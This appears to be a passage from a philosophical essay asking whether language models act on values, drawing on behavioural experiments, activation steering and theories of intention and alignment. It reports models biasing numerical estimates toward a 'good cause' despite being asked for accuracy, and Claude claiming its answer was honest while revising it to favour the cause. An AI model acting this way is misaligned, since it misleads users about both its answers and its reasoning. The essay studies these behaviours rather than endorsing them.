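where p is the share of estimates on the good side. The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means that around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of estimates.

Both versions had the same giraffes and the same request for accuracy. They differed only in which side helped the good cause, and the models' estimates changed with it. So the good cause made a difference to what the models did, in much the way that List and Menzies require. The models also meet Sehon's condition that an agent would have acted differently if the goal had required it. Of these studies of model behaviour, this one comes closest to showing a machine acting on a value.

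It is less clear which value the bias reflects. The bias was about as high as in any version when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate decided only who would pick the charity, Claude models leaned towards letting the user pick. Perhaps the models care about good causes, or perhaps they tend to steer towards whatever outcome the conversation presents as nicer. Betley and colleagues say that they infer the values from behaviour and do not claim that the models pursue them elsewhere.

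The models' accounts of this also differed. In one run, the good cause would receive money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude began at 54 million, went down to 48 million, called that its honest answer regardless of the framing, and kept revising until it reached 36 million. Alibaba's Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause. If the nurse behaved like Claude, Doris could say she was expressing a value she would not admit to and giving up the accuracy she claimed to aim for.

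Another experiment connects what models say with what they do more closely than the questionnaires did. Betley and colleagues asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, even though the choice was supposed to be random. A preference for hiking is hardly a value in Scheffler's sense, but these models' reports did predict their behaviour.

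It can also be unclear whether a value belongs to the model or to the agent built around it. Developers increasingly put models inside agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. According to *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), an agent's values can differ from those of the model inside it, and they shift with the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If the hospital's chatbot is honest with one harness and evasive with another, it may be a mistake to call the model honest.

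### Changing what a model represents

When researchers stimulated monkeys' brains, the monkeys chose differently between the same drinks. The same kind of experiment is much easier on a language model, because researchers can read and change every number in it. As a model processes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these lists, like north-east on a map, that corresponds to a value.

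Suppose, for simplicity, that the activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and that the direction for equality is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how strongly equality is present. Researchers can change this measure by adding the direction to the activation or subtracting it, which they call steering. Adding it changes the activation to (2.6, 1.8) and raises the measure to 3. Subtracting it instead would lower the measure to 1.

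Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested steering on six small models and ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity. They found a direction for each value from abstract discussions of it. The same directions also picked out stories that illustrated a value without naming it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. Steering a model towards a value made it more likely to choose the option that fitted the value and to say that a story was about the value. Steering it away made both less likely. But steering did not change the model's judgments about abstract discussions.

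Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in the models. They also partly mention a simpler explanation. The models were already almost certain about the abstract discussions, whereas the researchers had removed near-certain cases from the other two tests. A small push matters more when a choice is close, just as the order of names on a ballot matters more to a voter who is nearly indifferent.

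These experiments show that a state which carries information about equality can affect whether a model favours equality. A causal theorist hopes to find such an effect, but steering may just make the subject of equality more prominent. The steered model became more likely to say that stories were about equality, as well as more likely to choose it. An opponent of equality also has states that represent equality, and they do not make him value it. The direction probably represents more than an English word, because *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that directions found in English still worked in other languages, with only a moderate loss.

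The other difficulty is that a model may not normally use a state, even if changing that state *can* change its behaviour. A drug might make the nurse more generous, but that would not show that she gives to charity because of the same chemistry. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this point about language models. Different changes to a model's internal state can have the same effect on its answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence about what the model normally relies on. Researchers should also check whether the model's later calculations use the altered state as its supposed meaning would predict. Davidson needed a similar condition to exclude the climber, whose desire caused his hand to open, but caused it in the wrong way.

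### Intention as choice with commitment

In 1990, long before language models, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to define commitment precisely enough to build it into a machine. They started from Bratman's theory of plans, and called their paper "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". An agent's beliefs leave many possible futures open. Choosing means picking out some of these futures, and the agent's goals are whatever is true in all the ones it picks. Leaving out some technical detail, an agent has a *persistent goal* that something be the case if:

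- it believes that this is not the case now;
- it has the goal that this will be the case later;
- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that this has come about or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque defined intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it, where the agent believes just beforehand that it is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents, such as when a nephew on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs him over and kills him. The nephew has reached his goal, but he did not believe that he was about to kill anyone. Cohen and Levesque also defined commitments that depend on a reason, so that an agent may drop a goal when it no longer believes the reason holds.

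Their definition distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A woman who wants a tooth filled may expect the filling to hurt. If she learns that it will not, she still wants the filling, and she does not look for pain elsewhere. So her persistent goal was to have the tooth filled, and the pain was only something she expected.

A hospital robot could meet this definition. If it has to deliver medicine to a ward and finds the lift broken, it looks for another lift, and it stops only when it has delivered the medicine or believes that it can't. But the definition doesn't allow for breaking a commitment, because anyone who drops a goal while still believing that he could achieve it never had a persistent goal. Sartre's gambler would therefore never have been committed to stopping, though he and his family think he was.

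A commitment also has to affect behaviour at the right time. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that a standing intention can lie dormant and does not determine when to act on it. In his example, an assistant notices a fault at its user's workplace, messages from the user's family and signs that the user has not moved for hours, and has to judge which matters most at that moment. Cohen and Levesque's definition does not help it decide, because the definition is the same for every goal, and a robot could be as committed to counting floor tiles as to delivering medicine.

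The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that machines lacked this sense of what matters. In a 1979 essay, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that people who cared about nothing could not understand ordinary stories. In one of Aesop's fables, for example, a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off its tail. When the farmer later proposes peace, the snake replies that the farmer will never forget his dead son, nor will the snake forget its lost tail. Haugeland thought that readers see the point because they know what it is to lose something that matters to them.

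This argument is weaker in one respect now that chatbots can explain such fables well. Either they care about things or a good explanation doesn't require caring. Haugeland's defenders will say that chatbots draw on the writing of people who do care. That is a fair reply, but it means that explaining stories is no longer a test of caring. His conclusion could still be true. If the robot fails to deliver the medicine, the patient suffers, but it isn't obvious that anything bad happens to the robot. It can have a persistent goal without minding whether it succeeds.

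Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, distinguish weak from strong alignment more by what a system understands than by what it cares about. A system is weakly aligned if it happens to behave well because of its instructions or programming. For example, it can protect privacy by following a list of personal details that it must not reveal. A list like this can't protect dignity, because there are endless ways to humiliate people. To be strongly aligned, a system must understand what human values are, and be able to reason about what agents intend and represent what their actions will cause.

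Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three answered correctly when asked directly about dignity, but they mostly failed to notice threats to human values in four scenarios that did not mention those values. Those systems are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between weak and strong alignment is still useful, and it resembles the one between acting in line with a value and acting on it. But strong alignment is not enough for acting on a value, since a torturer can understand dignity very well and still violate it. Khamassi and colleagues allow that a system could meet all three conditions for strong alignment and still have the wrong priorities, or even intend to be misaligned.

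### Whether values from training can be a model's own

If a nurse's parents praised her for telling the truth, nobody says that her honesty is only her upbringing. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, though people often say that its honesty is only its training because its developers rewarded honest answers. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, points out that children are agents as intelligent as the people who produce them, that their values may differ from their parents', and that parents have only ever had partial control over them. He thinks that talking is essential to how adults pass on their values.

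If the objection is that a value from outside can never be one's own, this reply defeats it, since by that standard nobody has values of their own. On Dretske's theory, training is even an advantage, since it could give a model states that affect its behaviour because of what they indicate.

Training a model is quite different from an ordinary conversation with a child. A girl whose father tells her not to lie can ask him why, find his answer unconvincing, and later reject the rule because of something else she values. When developers train a model, a procedure adjusts its numbers to make rewarded answers more likely, whether or not the model could give a good reason for them. This is closer to Mele's thought experiment in which Beth wakes up with her colleague's values after secret brain surgery.

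The comparison with Beth is also inexact because the surgery overrode values she already had, whereas a model has none at the start of its training. Small children also learn from smiles and scolding long before they can weigh reasons. So perhaps how an agent first got a value matters less than what it can do with it afterwards. The nurse can examine her honesty in light of her kindness, and change. A chatbot can have the same argument with a user, but the conversation does not normally alter what it learned in training.

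Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, argues that current language models have only "value-shaped behavior" and have not made any values their own, partly because they have no lasting interaction with a world. He suggests judging a system by whether it recognises morally relevant facts, reacts to them appropriately, would have reacted differently to different reasons, and keeps coherent values across situations. He has not yet reported any experiments. He expects that agents will need a kind of childhood to pass such tests, but the tests do not depend on where a value came from, so if a model passed them, it would not matter that training had produced its values.

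The objection may instead mean that training teaches a model only what to say. The comparison with upbringing does not answer this, because children can learn good manners without caring about anybody. The experiments on giraffe spots are more relevant. Presumably no developer rewarded Claude for fudging estimates to help charities, yet Claude did it while denying that it would. Its training therefore left it with a tendency to do more than produce the kind of sentences its developers wanted. The experiments do not show whether this tendency is a value or only an exaggerated wish to please.

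### What would count as acting on a value

A causal theorist would count the chatbot as acting on honesty if it told the frightened man the truth because of a state that represents honesty as worth keeping to. Two findings together would be good evidence of this. The first is that weakening the state makes the chatbot lie more often, even in conversations where nobody has mentioned honesty. The second is that the state responds to whether an answer would mislead the man, not to how polite it is, and that the chatbot's later calculations use the state accordingly. Steering experiments have provided a small part of this evidence in small models. A causal theorist who agrees with Scheffler about emotions would still not be satisfied.

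Sehon's theory might already apply to the models that changed their estimates to help the good cause, if the cause was of value *to them*, but that is hard to establish from behaviour alone. Anscombe's theory could, more strangely, treat Qwen and Claude differently. Qwen wrote that it was aiming at a number that would help the good cause, and then gave one. Claude gave such a number while writing that it was ignoring the bet. If both statements were sincere, her theory implies that Qwen acted for the sake of the good cause and Claude did not, even if the same kind of process produced both numbers. Someone who finds this implausible has another reason to agree with Davidson.

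Sartre contrasted people with a paper-knife, whose maker decides what it is for before it exists. He would say honesty can matter to the chatbot only in light of something it is trying to do, and that so far the hospital and the developers have decided what that is. If the chatbot took up a project nobody had given it, and told the truth for the sake of that project, he would have to reconsider. But Taylor's student did not choose to love his mother, so a project may not have to begin with a choice.

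Defenders of the summons view would want the chatbot to see that it ought to tell the man the truth, and to be able to refuse without a random number causing the refusal. No behaviour could prove that it meets these conditions, because a calculation might have produced any refusal we observed. Hartmann relied instead on people's awareness of determining themselves. A chatbot's report of the same awareness would be hard to interpret, because it learned to talk about freedom from people describing their own. A colleague who hears the nurse tell a patient the truth cannot observe the nurse's freedom to lie either, but the colleague has faced that choice herself.
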